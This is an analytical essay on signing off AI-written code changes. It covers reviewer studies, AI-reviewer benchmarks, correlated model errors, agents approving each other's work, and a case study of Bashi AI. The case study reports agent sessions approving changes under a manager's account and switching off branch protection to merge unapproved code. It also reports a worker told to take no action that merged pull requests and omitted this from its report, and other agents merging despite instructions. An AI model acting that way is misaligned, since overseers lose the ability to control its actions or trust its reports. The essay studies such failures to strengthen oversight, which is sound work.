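For *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. When asked about a refactor (a change that reorganises code without altering what it does) that had passed its automated checks, 52.3% said they would probably accept a person's version without asking for more explanation, and 19.7% said the same of an AI's. Rahman and colleagues call that gap an upper bound because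 the question about AI was worded differently and always came second.

Reviewers in this account say they are stricter with agents' work than with people's. In Yu and colleagues' data for June 2025, however, reviewers approved agents' work about ten percentage points more often than people's. The two groups of reviewers differ, as do the dates, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that reviewers do what they report.

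Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, again relying on self-report. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents write, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without looking closely. The 64% figure overstates how general the habit is, since the figures for single kinds of action ranged from 21%, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, to 36%, for using the internet or connected tools.

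People who reviewed code carefully were hardly any better at reviewing their agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. An agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving a trace in the diff, so a signature on the code doesn't cover what the agent did while writing it.

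Knowing the dangers didn't seem to help either. Wu and colleagues found the habit in 70% of people who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, and in 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts. For most kinds of action, developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving without close review more often than others did.

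### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users accept 93% of the prompts that ask permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic warns that so many prompts lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% approval rate could come from either careful or careless review. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, of which 70 deserve refusal. One reads everything and refuses exactly those 70. The other refuses 70 at random and catches only about five of the prompts that deserve refusal. Both have an approval rate of 93%. If only ten prompts had deserved refusal, a perfect user would have approved 99%, so a rate of 93% would suggest too much caution.

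To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would have to publish the share of prompts that deserved refusal and the share of those that users refused. It collected 52 real cases in which Claude tried to go beyond what the user wanted, but it doesn't say how many came from sessions where an employee refused the action and how many from sessions where someone flagged it afterwards. Even those counts would overstate how often users refuse harmful actions, because they leave out the ones nobody noticed.

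### Experiments on reviewers

The direct way to test a signer is to plant known faults and count how many the signer finds. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) set up most of this experiment in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. They gave 32 software practitioners four short Python files with planted faults and tracked their eye movements. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a given passage with its label, and others saw it without.

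Participants spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer for more complex passages. But their eyes moved across it in steps of about the same length, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that they read no more thoroughly. The team didn't count the faults participants found. An earlier eye-tracking study they cite linked more time spent on faulty code to finding more faults, so the label may have helped. The design isolates the effect of believing that an AI wrote the code, but it can't show whether people catch the mistakes that agents actually make.

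Participants also had a generous time limit of up to ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines. At that pace, reviewing the 922-line pull request at Bashi AI would take about two hours.

Signers often see an AI reviewer's comments before deciding, as Vercel's engineers do for high-risk changes. In a controlled study summarised in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), such comments shifted expert developers' attention and led them to find more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones. The comments didn't save time or make the developers more confident. A better AI reviewer might change that result. But if signers look mainly where the AI points, they are least likely to find the faults it missed, which are the ones signers are supposed to catch.

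None of these experiments measures how often people catch serious faults in agents' work. Evidence from practice does not establish this either. Meta found that human reviewers would apparently have caught none of RADAR's incidents, but those incidents came from changes that RADAR had selected because they looked safe.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made a broader case against relying on human approval in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that let governments use algorithms on condition that people oversee them. The policies assume that a person can tell when the algorithm is wrong and will then overrule it. Green argues from experiments and case studies that people defer to faulty advice and often overrule the algorithm in the wrong cases.

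Green argues that the oversight requirement then does harm itself, because it makes a doubtful system look safe enough to adopt and shifts blame from the officials who chose the system to the employee who was supposed to catch its errors. He wants agencies to show first that the algorithm is suitable, and then to provide evidence that people can oversee it as the policy demands.

Software engineers can check far more than an official can. A judge can't test a prediction that a defendant will reoffend before ruling, but an engineer can run the code, try an awkward input and compare the result with the requirement. These checks help only if the engineer does them, and 50 seconds isn't enough time.

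Another reply is that an imperfect check is still worth having, which is true as long as nobody else takes less care because of it. If a signer catches a fifth of the faults that reach them, a fifth fewer get through. But suppose an author working alone would fix 60% of the faults in a change, leaving 40%. If the author takes less care because a colleague will sign, and fixes only 40%, then 60% reach the colleague. The colleague catches a fifth of those, so 48% get through, more than if the author had worked alone.

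Green's proposal is compatible with human signatures, and change control can meet his standard of evidence more easily than most government work can. An organisation that requires signatures can measure how many faults its signers catch.

### Detection, deterrence and responsibility

One reason to require a signature is to catch faults. A signature may also deter people from submitting bad work and establish who is accountable for the result. These benefits depend on different things, so evidence against one isn't evidence against all three.

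Detection requires the signer to find the fault, so someone who approves a change without reading it detects nothing. The evidence that human signatures work at high volume is weakest for detection.

A human signature deters misconduct only if the person submitting a change thinks someone might actually review it, so a signature that everyone knows to be automatic deters nobody. Deterrence works mainly on people, including those who direct agents, because an agent has no job to lose. It doesn't require anyone to read every change closely. If a company picks 5% of changes at random for a review that catches 80% of deliberate sabotage, each bad change has a 4% chance of being discovered. An employee who slips in 50 of them has an 87% chance of being caught at least once, but an employee who needs only one will succeed 96% of the time. Random checks therefore deter repeated small frauds reasonably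 well but are a poor defence against a single ruinous change.

A team can be accountable for code that nobody read or clearly endorsed. Chung distinguishes endorsement, which is someone's clear acceptance of a particular pull request, from accountability for the code once it has merged. The reviewers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed seem to want whoever submits the work to take on that accountability, since 41.8% looked for evidence that a known person would maintain an AI-written change before they would review it. A named owner can meet that demand without a second person's signature.

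### Checking against something outside the change

A signer who reads only the diff can tell whether the code is consistent with itself. Whether it does the right thing depends on facts the diff may not contain, such as what the customer asked for, how the rest of the system behaves, or what the law requires.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) illustrates the difference with a test of AI reviewers on small Python functions, each with one planted bug. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much subject knowledge a reviewer needed to recognise the bug. When reviewers caught a bug every time, the code contained clues to it. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, the AI reviewer questioned an assumption about sorting instead and declared the function correct. A person who didn't know which method the business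 required would probably have missed the bug too, because the code was internally consistent.

When an agent writes both the code and its tests, one misunderstanding can shape both and the tests will still pass, so tests are an outside check only if they come from another source. The original request to the agent can also serve as an outside check, at least for catching work that departs from it. In the eye-tracking experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt shown with the labelled code, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background.

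When Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners how their reviewing had changed, 125 of the 200 who gave a substantive answer described more active checking, such as running the code themselves or trying unusual cases. Some wanted evidence suited to the risk of the change. For a database migration, one asked for the database's plan for running the query, the size of the table and a note on how to undo the change. A signer can compare those with the live system in a few minutes, and may learn more than from an hour of reading the script. The equivalent in a plant would be to run new controller logic on a test rig and compare the valve movements with the process requirements.

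An organisation can test whether its signers catch faults by planting some. If they caught 20 out of 40, the true catch rate would probably lie between 35% and 65%, which is a rough estimate but more than most organisations have now. The planted faults should resemble the mistakes that agents make in that system and arrive at the usual pace, because signers who know they are being tested will read more carefully. A separate control must stop the planted changes from merging even if a signer approves them.

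## Can one AI system independently check another's work?

An AI reviewer can read every change in full, but it may share the weaknesses of the agent that wrote the change. A second signer needs to be independent of the author in authority, information and errors. The author must not be able to give the approval or control whoever gives it. The signer must be able to check the author's claims against evidence the author didn't supply, and the two should not tend to miss the same faults.

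Two agents with separate accounts can have separate authority without providing an independent check. Suppose a coding agent misreads a rule about rounding refunds and repeats the mistake in the code, the tests and the description of the change. A reviewing agent, running the same model under its own account, reads only that material and approves it. The system accepts the approval because the accounts differ, but the review adds almost no assurance that the change is correct.

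Using different models doesn't make up for giving them all the same information. One review task in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* involved a change to Selenium, a browser-testing tool. A code comment and the change description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition didn't do that, but all the models endorsed it.

### The chance that both reviewers miss a fault

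Suppose that one reviewer misses a fault with probability *p*₁ and another with probability *p*₂, and that *r* is the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If the correlation *r* between two reviewers' misses is 0, the misses are independent, and reviewers who each miss 10% of faults will both miss 1%. If *r* is 0.5, they will both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 faulty changes, each reviewer would miss 100. Both would miss the same 10 if *r* is 0, or the same 55 if *r* is 0.5.

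The formula also applies to two people, who may have learned the same habits on the same team. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

An organisation that plants faults to test its signers can also use them to estimate *r*. If two reviewers each miss 20 out of 100 planted faults, they would have about four misses in common by chance. If they have 12 in common, *r* is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5.

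### Detection and false alarms

Published miss rates for AI reviewers depend heavily on the test. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* used 1,000 real changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people had found before or after merging. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) traced 174 known defects in Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) counted how many of the issues raised by human reviewers were also found by AI reviewers. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) asked six recent, mostly small models whether short programs met a written requirement.

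| Source | AI reviewer | Share of faults or issues found |
|---|---|---|
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Claude Opus 5 | 71.9%, within its top five findings |
| *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.7%, within its top five findings |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Tools including Claude Code, Codex and Devin Review | About 40% |
| Pereira and colleagues | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | About 33% |
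| Pereira and colleagues | Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% |
| Farrag | Six recent models | About 99% |

Checking a short program against a stated requirement takes little outside information, which probably explains the 99%. Bugs in real changes often depend on other files or on how the project works. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, detection fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs in those changes were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source changes.

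The six strongest models opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%, so access to the code wasn't the main obstacle. Agents could have checked the author's claims by running code, but they spent only about 8% of their turns doing so.

Detection rose from 47.7% to 71.9% in five months of 2026, so the 33% for GPT-5.2 is probably a poor guide to current reviewers. Pereira and colleagues conclude from that 33% that agents should assist human reviewers but not control merges. Their result for Google's Gemini Code Assist may remain valid for longer. Its comments were useful 78% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects, so a team that judged it by the usefulness of its comments would badly overrate it as a signer.

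A signer must also let good changes through. Farrag's reviewers rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when a longer prompt also asked them to explain the problem and propose a fix. Farrag was replicating *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), which found that models invented requirements, worried about unlikely inputs and treated slow code as wrong. With the longer prompt, those models rejected about 61% of correct programs on average. Farrag's newer models rejected 20.3% under the original scoring, and that rate fell much further once Farrag accounted for programs that the benchmark had wrongly labelled correct.

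Even rejecting 5.9% of good changes is a lot when faults are rare. If ten changes in 100 are faulty, a reviewer with Farrag's rates will reject about ten bad changes and five good ones. If only one in 100 is faulty, it will reject about six good changes for every bad one, and engineers may well start overriding it. Real changes also get more comments than short programs do. At Anthropic, the company's AI reviewer reports at least one finding on 84% of pull requests over 1,000 lines, so a gate that required a review with no findings would stop most large changes.

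The results for Claude Opus 5 also give a rough estimate of *r* for a person and an AI reviewer. The benchmark took equal numbers of bugs found before and after merging, so people had missed half of them before merging. Opus 5 missed 28.1%, and both missed 17.9%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 14.1%, so *r* is about 0.17. This low value is encouraging for pairing a person with an AI, but the true correlation is probably higher because the benchmark can't include bugs that nobody ever found.

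### Mistakes that models share

The broadest evidence on shared errors comes from models that are now out of date. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. A signer with the same blind spots as the author of a change would fail in the same way.

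*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. This number shouldn't be used directly in the formula, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and a reviewer can test code by running it, which isn't possible with a forecast.

Two newer experiments tested whether models make the same mistakes when they write programs. One of them, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), tested 12 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to DeepSeek-V3.2, on 224 contest problems. If one program fails 3 of 10 tests and another fails 2, they would share an average of 3 × 2 / 10, or 0.6, failures by chance. About 66% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. This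 rose to 72% on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, where a second reviewer would be most useful.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents running models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and tested 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent products, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 34 of 52 pairs from the same product.

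Both experiments tested authors, and a model reviewing work may notice a fault that it would have made when writing. The experiments are a good reason to doubt that *r* is near 0 for two AI reviewers, but they don't give its value.

### Reviewing one's own work

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues linked GPT-4's preference for its own text to its ability to recognise that text. But a model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing ten models, up to GPT-5, on the same work and changing only where it appeared in the conversation.

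When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, it rated a patch that passed its tests above one that failed about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the patch was in GPT-5's previous message, and to 89% when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in a single reply. The ratings rose mainly for bad patches. In one setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve a patch written by following an attacker's planted instructions.

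Telling a model who wrote the patch barely changed its rating, so adding "another model wrote this" to the prompt does not fix the bias. Reviewing the patch in a fresh conversation mostly removes it. A company could easily miss the bias when testing its reviewer, because the bias often disappears when the model reviews other models' work. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 separated GPT-5's good and bad patches 99% of the time wherever they appeared.

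A fresh conversation doesn't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. When the same model checked them, it scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one on a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms. That difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the fresh session also lacked the original request.

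### Other models, votes and tests

Song found more benefit in changing the model. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the work together caught 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the model that wrote the work. Song also discloses that the records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output, which makes the comparison hard to verify.

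On real changes, mixing models helped even less. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a single GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer caught 57.3% of bugs within its top five findings. Pooling three GPT-5.6 Sol reviews raised this to 60.8%, and pooling reviews from three different models gave 59.8%. Asking one GPT-5.6 Sol reviewer for a more comprehensive list gave 62.7%, at about a quarter of the cost of three reviews.

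Monperrus proposes requiring several agents to all agree. A majority vote would block fewer sound changes. If three reviewers each miss 10% of faults and wrongly object to 5% of sound changes, and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote misses 2.8% of faults and blocks 0.7% of sound changes.

Shared errors reduce that benefit. Nogueira and colleagues had sets of five programs vote on the right output, and gained only 44% of the reliability that independent failures would have allowed. When one model had written all five, they gained 24%. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. Ron and colleagues found that voting in threes cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but one very bad program had caused more than half of all the failures, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Voting left the mistakes that programs had in common, and the 95th percentile barely moved,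 from 429 failures to 419.

A deterministic test, which always gives the same verdict on the same code, errs in different ways from a model. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, and they still permitted 78.1% of such operations. When Jing repeated a case, the verdicts agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Fixed rules can miss a forbidden command in an unfamiliar form that a model would recognise, while a model can recognise the command and still permit it because the request sounds authorised. Pairing a deterministic test with a model is therefore a promising way to lower *r*, though Jing didn't test the combination.

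Jing's rule-based gate, combined with a sandbox, cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7%. Much of the protection came from the sandbox, since 30.8% of attacks succeeded without it. The system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined AI agents' failures in engineering calculations. In 71 of them (28.5%), the agent's code and the reference results for its own tests shared an unchecked assumption or error. The model Kimi K3, for example, misread a property of a metal and used the same misreading to work out what its tests should expect. A test may also check nothing. Farrag found that one set of tests in the earlier study's benchmark never ran because the code defined the checks without calling them.

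### Agents that approve through one another

Jing quotes a warning from the vendor Kovrr that separation of duties works because people can't approve their own requests, but agents can "by routing through each other". Suppose agent A writes a change and asks agent B to approve it. B passes the security question to agent C, and C asks A, which knows the code best, whether the change is safe. C passes A's answer back to B, which approves the change. Each step looks sensible and the log shows three parties, but A has in effect approved its own work. A could get the same result more directly by starting the reviewing agent itself, writing its instructions and choosing which files it reads.

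Repeated requests can have a similar effect. If a reviewer wrongly approves a particular bad change 10% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, an author that can ask five times has a 41% chance of getting an approval. The author needn't intend to deceive, because an agent told to get a change merged may simply try again. OpenAI's limit on repeated refusals restricts this for single Codex actions. At a merge gate, a refusal would also have to apply to slightly edited versions of the change, or the author could change a blank line and ask again.

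People can also trade approvals, as Alice and Bob could under dynamic separation of duty. The risk is greater with two agents working for the same operator, because they often share the goal of finishing the task. Agents might also collude deliberately, and separate accounts would do little to stop them.

A company can check for self-approval by asking who writes the reviewer's instructions, who chooses what it reads and who can rerun the review after a refusal. If the authoring agent can do any of these, the reviewer isn't a separate party, even if it has its own account.

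## A company whose agents approved changes through a manager's account

At Bashi AI, a London credit-analysis startup, agents had no accounts of their own. They opened, approved and merged pull requests through the accounts of the people who ran them, so GitHub recorded an agent's approval the same way as a person's. Manji, the company's technical lead, studied twelve weeks of this work, ending in mid-October 2026, while Bashi was preparing for a SOC 2 audit.

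Three people worked in the repository: Manji and two engineers he manages. Over the twelve weeks, 786 pull requests merged. Manji linked agents to 657 of them (84%), partly from markers in the commits and partly by inference.

Besides GitHub's records, Manji had saved transcripts of agent sessions (individual runs of an agent) from his own machine. By matching the commands in the transcripts to GitHub's records, he could tell which of his account's actions an agent had carried out. He had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and his own covered only 30 days.

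Manji directed the agents he was studying, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record, and wrote the paper with help from Claude. Much of what he reports reflects badly on his own controls, so he doesn't seem to have set out to flatter the company, but he could easily have missed incidents or left some out.

### Testing every merge against the rule

Under Bashi's rule, someone other than the author had to approve a change and a required check had to pass. For each merge, Manji tested whether both had happened beforehand and on the exact version that merged. Suppose an engineer approves a change at 10:00, the author adds a commit at 10:05, and the change merges at 10:10. The change fails the test because the engineer approved an earlier version and nobody approved the one that merged.

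An approval counts if it came from an account other than the one that opened the pull request. Manji left out 63 pull requests from a bot that updates dependencies and tested the other 723.

| Period | Merged into | Merges | Passed the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, before 28 September | Any branch | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | Any branch | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October | Main | 263 | 263 |
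| Enforced, from 3 October | Other branches | 10 | 4 |

Most of the failures during setup came from missing approvals. The required check passed before 379 of the 391 merges, but 264 had no prior approval from a second account, and another 22 had approval only for an earlier version. These merges didn't break the rule, because the team only began working under it on 28 September.

The perfect result for main is good evidence that branch protection works when it is switched on, though it was enforced for only two weeks. From 28 September, GitHub also correctly cancelled 106 approvals on 84 pull requests because later commits had changed them. All but one of the 84 pull requests were approved again before merging. The exception was a release that merged while enforcement was off and was approved five hours later.

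### The 71 approvals

All 263 merges into main had a valid approval from a second account. Manji then looked at which account had given it.

| Valid approval came from | Pull request opened through | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | Manji's account, by an agent session | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's account | 7 |
| Manji's account | An engineer's account | 71 |

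An agent session submitted the approval in all 71 cases in the last row, or 27% of the merges. In 57 of them, the change also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on it for the engineer, so one agent built the change and another agent session approved it, while GitHub's records showed one person checking another's work. The two agents worked for different people, so this isn't quite the same as an agent approving its own change.

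The pattern went beyond those 71 merges. From 28 September, agent sessions submitted all 88 approvals that Manji's account gave on the engineers' pull requests, not counting approvals that GitHub later cancelled. Sessions also issued nearly all of the account's merges. The account gave about five approvals a day, so one person could probably have read the changes, although Manji was also directing the agents.

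A small script gave most of the approvals after confirming that the required check had passed on the latest version. The gate already enforced that check, so an approval added something only if someone or something had examined the code first. The transcripts show that a model reviewed changes beforehand, but not whether Manji read them.

Manji himself may have made the decision on any number of the 71 changes that reached main, from none to all of them. He might have read a change carefully and told a session to approve it, glanced at the model's summary and agreed, or left the decision to the session. All three would leave the same record on GitHub. Manji kept no note of which decisions he made, so even he can't now say how many were his.

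The other 192 merges also can't serve as a comparison group with confirmed human approval, because agents may have submitted some of the engineers' approvals too. Manji couldn't check this without transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer told him that agents drafted the reviews but the engineer decided what to post.

Studies of public repositories have a similar limitation. Chung found 21 merges by automated accounts with no recorded review, but couldn't tell whether a person had set up an automatic merge or an agent had decided to merge.

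More detailed records of accounts wouldn't solve this. The author's name on a commit is only text supplied by the program that sends it, so anyone with write access can enter someone else's name. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) describes a new record of the account that logged in and sent each commit. This makes it harder to impersonate a colleague, but the record would still show Manji's account for Bashi's sessions, because they were logged in as Manji.

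On GitHub, Copilot can approve a change only where an administrator has allowed it. At Bashi, no administrator had to allow agents to approve changes, because an approval from any session using Manji's credentials already counted.

### Switching the gate off

Manji's account could also change the branch protection settings, so a session using its credentials to approve changes could also suspend the approval requirement. Sessions suspended the requirement several times before 3 October.

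On 25 September at 12:59 UTC, a session extended the rule to administrators, who are exempt by default on GitHub. At 14:03 another session restored the exemption. That session and the workers it directed merged nine pull requests as administrators, then reapplied the rule at 16:19. Ten pull requests merged that day, and none had approval.

Four days later, a script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the setting ten seconds afterwards. From 30 September, during what Bashi had recorded as an emergency change, scripts exempted administrators before each merge and removed the exemption immediately after it. GitHub's settings show only current values, so someone who looked a minute later would have found the rule in force.

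Eighteen merges failed the test during the transition. One went into a branch that the rule didn't cover. The other 17 broke the rule under deliberate exceptions; 13 received approval afterwards and four never did. Every unapproved merge into a protected branch that week matches a settings change in the transcripts.

Every settings change that Manji found came from an agent session, but a person may have told the agents to switch the gate off, particularly during the emergency. The transcripts also don't include changes made through GitHub's web pages. GitHub's audit log might have recorded those, but Manji didn't have it and relied partly on a change log that agents had helped to write.

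That log was wrong at least once. On 1 October, with enforcement off, the script that merged changes was the only remaining check on test results. After a failed job was rerun, the script read a combined status for the pull request instead of the result of the required check on the latest version. It treated four pull requests as passing and merged them, and the log recorded all four as passing. Three had failed their tests, and the fourth had no test run that began before the merge.

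The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main, so these four changes may not have caused the failure. But the script's error shows why Manji recomputed the results from GitHub's records. Bashi has since changed the script to read the required check directly, and branch protection would now block a merge with that check failing even if the script misread the result again.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

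On 14 October, with the gate fully enforced on main, an agent merged six changes on out-of-date approvals without breaking any rule. Agent sessions had redesigned part of Bashi's interface in a stack of eight pull requests, each building on the one below, which lets reviewers take a large change in parts. Only the bottom pull request would merge into main, and each of the others would merge into the branch beneath it.

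One engineer approved all eight changes between 17:05 and 17:15, with a written review of 459 to 870 characters on each. At 17:16:43 the orchestrator, a session that coordinates other sessions, issued a single command that merged the upper seven from the top down in 58 seconds.

Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so when the command reached that pull request, the engineer's approval applied to an older version and the required check hadn't run on the new one. Only the topmost pull request, which nothing had merged into, still had a valid approval and check. On the other six, the check began about 8 to 11 minutes after the merge and passed.

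GitHub blocked none of this because its protection rules apply only to branches that an administrator names or matches with a pattern, and Bashi had protected only main and production. Bashi intended to combine a stack on working branches and apply the gate to the result, which Manji considers reasonable. He also points out that a person could have run the same command just as fast, though at Bashi agents used such commands routinely.

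The gate did work on the combined change, which had 1,325 lines in 56 files. GitHub cancelled the engineer's earlier approval, the engineer approved the new version at 17:51:59, and the change merged after the check passed. Reading 1,325 lines would take almost three hours at the pace Khojah and colleagues allowed in their eye-tracking study, but the new approval came 34 minutes after the stack was combined. The engineer had already approved each part, so a second full reading may not have been necessary. But GitHub's records can't show how closely the engineer read the parts or the whole.

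### Instructions that agents didn't follow

Bashi had tried to restrict its agents with written instructions. On 19 August, Manji's team started a worker to do research and told it to report back and take no action. The worker merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. Its report didn't mention this, and the team found out through a routine query.

After mistakes like this, the team wrote corrections into files for later sessions to read. Of the 45 corrections it wrote between 21 September and 8 October, three had a mechanism that enforced them, seven had a partial mechanism, and 35 were only text. Manji sorted them with a model's help and nobody repeated the exercise independently, so the exact split is uncertain, but a few misclassified corrections wouldn't change the overall result much.

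The software founder Duncan Grazier describes a similar experience in *Only the Human Merges* (2026). A project called Whelk had a file with an instruction that agents must never merge, but on 24 September an agent merged a change. Four days later Grazier turned the rule into a permission on the server, and as of mid-November no agent had merged a change since. His rule against writing comments in the code remained only an instruction, and agents added about 1,200 comments in seven weeks.

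Both projects are small, and neither measured how often agents obeyed. An instruction that agents follow 99% of the time might be useful for matters of style, but it is a poor basis for separation of duties, since an agent that merges 100 changes a week would break it about once a week.

Bashi's branch protection stops an unapproved change from reaching main, but it doesn't stop a session from merging an approved change after someone has told the session not to.

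### The engineers' account of their reviews

Manji asked the two engineers, whom he calls E1 and E2, how they reviewed changes. He is their manager and they could hardly be anonymous, so they may have softened their criticism.

Their accounts gave 259 of the 360 approvals that remained valid from 28 September. On days when an engineer approved anything, the median was 6.5 approvals, a much lighter load than at a company like Anthropic. Even so, neither engineer fully agreed that they had read and understood every changed line. E1 rated that statement 3 out of 5, and E2 rated it 4. E1 wrote: "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line."

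E1 has agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then checks their findings, decides whether the review is fit to post, and keeps the decision to block a change. An approval from E1 therefore means a person checked what the agents found and accepted the change. But Manji notes that the person may never look at what the agents overlooked.

E1 was also often unsure who had prepared a change, rating the statement "I know whether they or an agent session prepared it" 2 out of 5, and said that knowing wouldn't change the review. E2 rated the statement 3.

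GitHub cancelled 106 approvals, 29 of them because a merge from main had updated the branch. E1 said that approving again took "close to zero" effort when the update left the diff unchanged. Requiring a new approval after every update protects against late additions, but it also gets reviewers used to approving without looking.

Both engineers said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff. E2 gave the example of boundary values, the largest and smallest inputs that a program should accept. E1 ran one agent-built change five times, and a test failed in three of the runs although the automated check had passed. The author fixed the problem before the merge.

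The gate also doesn't check the text of a review, so a condition written in an approval doesn't block a merge. On 16 October, just after the study period, E1 approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that would otherwise have looked valid. GitHub counted both reviews as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests merged through Manji's account without the fix. E1 later opened a separate pull request to make the fix for one of them. To hold back the merges, E1 would have had to request changes instead, which GitHub can treat as blocking.

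Reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests after 28 September, up from 2.7% before. The median time from opening to merging rose from 1 hour to 21.7 hours, while the number of merges per week almost tripled. In the same weeks, Bashi changed its tests and how it merged, and worked through a backlog, so none of these shifts can be attributed to the review rule.

### Before the audit

No auditor has tested Bashi's evidence. Manji expects one to examine changes that reached production, as 43 of the 71 had by the end of the study. The six stack merges on out-of-date approvals wouldn't be in that sample, because they went into working branches. Manji also expects the auditor to assume that he gave the 43 approvals himself unless the company explains otherwise.

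If Bashi tells the auditor that one person checks another's work, it can't show that this was true of those 43 changes. Manji proposes to disclose the agent-submitted approvals and plans to give the agents their own identities before the audit. He cites another software project that did the same in October after discovering the same problem. Three days after his study period ended, Bashi's agents were still using his account.

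## Keeping signing credentials and gate settings away from agents

At Bashi, the credentials that let an agent approve a change also let it turn off the approval rule. A company that wants agents to propose changes but never sign them has to make both actions impossible for them, because a written instruction works only when the agent follows it. On GitHub this takes several settings, and each one leaves a gap that another has to close.

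### An identity for each agent

Agents first need their own identities instead of working through people's accounts. On GitHub, an agent can run as an app, a program that an administrator installs with a fixed list of permissions. GitHub (2026) began offering partners' agents as apps in June. GitHub records such an agent's actions under the agent's own name, and an administrator can cut off its access without locking out an employee.

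Anthropic gives each agent one purpose and as few permissions as possible. Its incident-response agent can write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs. Clinton reports that after a model upgrade, this agent messaged another Claude agent, which could write code, and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate caught the request. The first agent needed only its permission to post messages to do this, so Clinton now counts any other agents an agent can reach as part of its access.

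Separate identities don't stop an agent from signing. On GitHub, an app needs write permission for pull requests to open one, and that same permission lets it submit reviews. As Manji points out, an administrator therefore can't let an agent propose changes while forbidding it to review them. A rule that only counts approvals would accept one agent's approval of another's pull request. GitHub Actions has the same limitation because, since May 2022, a single setting has controlled whether scripts can both create and approve pull requests.

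### Counting only people's approvals

Since GitHub can't stop such an agent from submitting an approval, the gate must not count it. Anthropic advises its customers to require a code owner's approval, give every path an owner and make sure all the owners are people. Manji recommends the same arrangement but hasn't tried it. Agents can still comment and approve, but their approvals don't meet the requirement.

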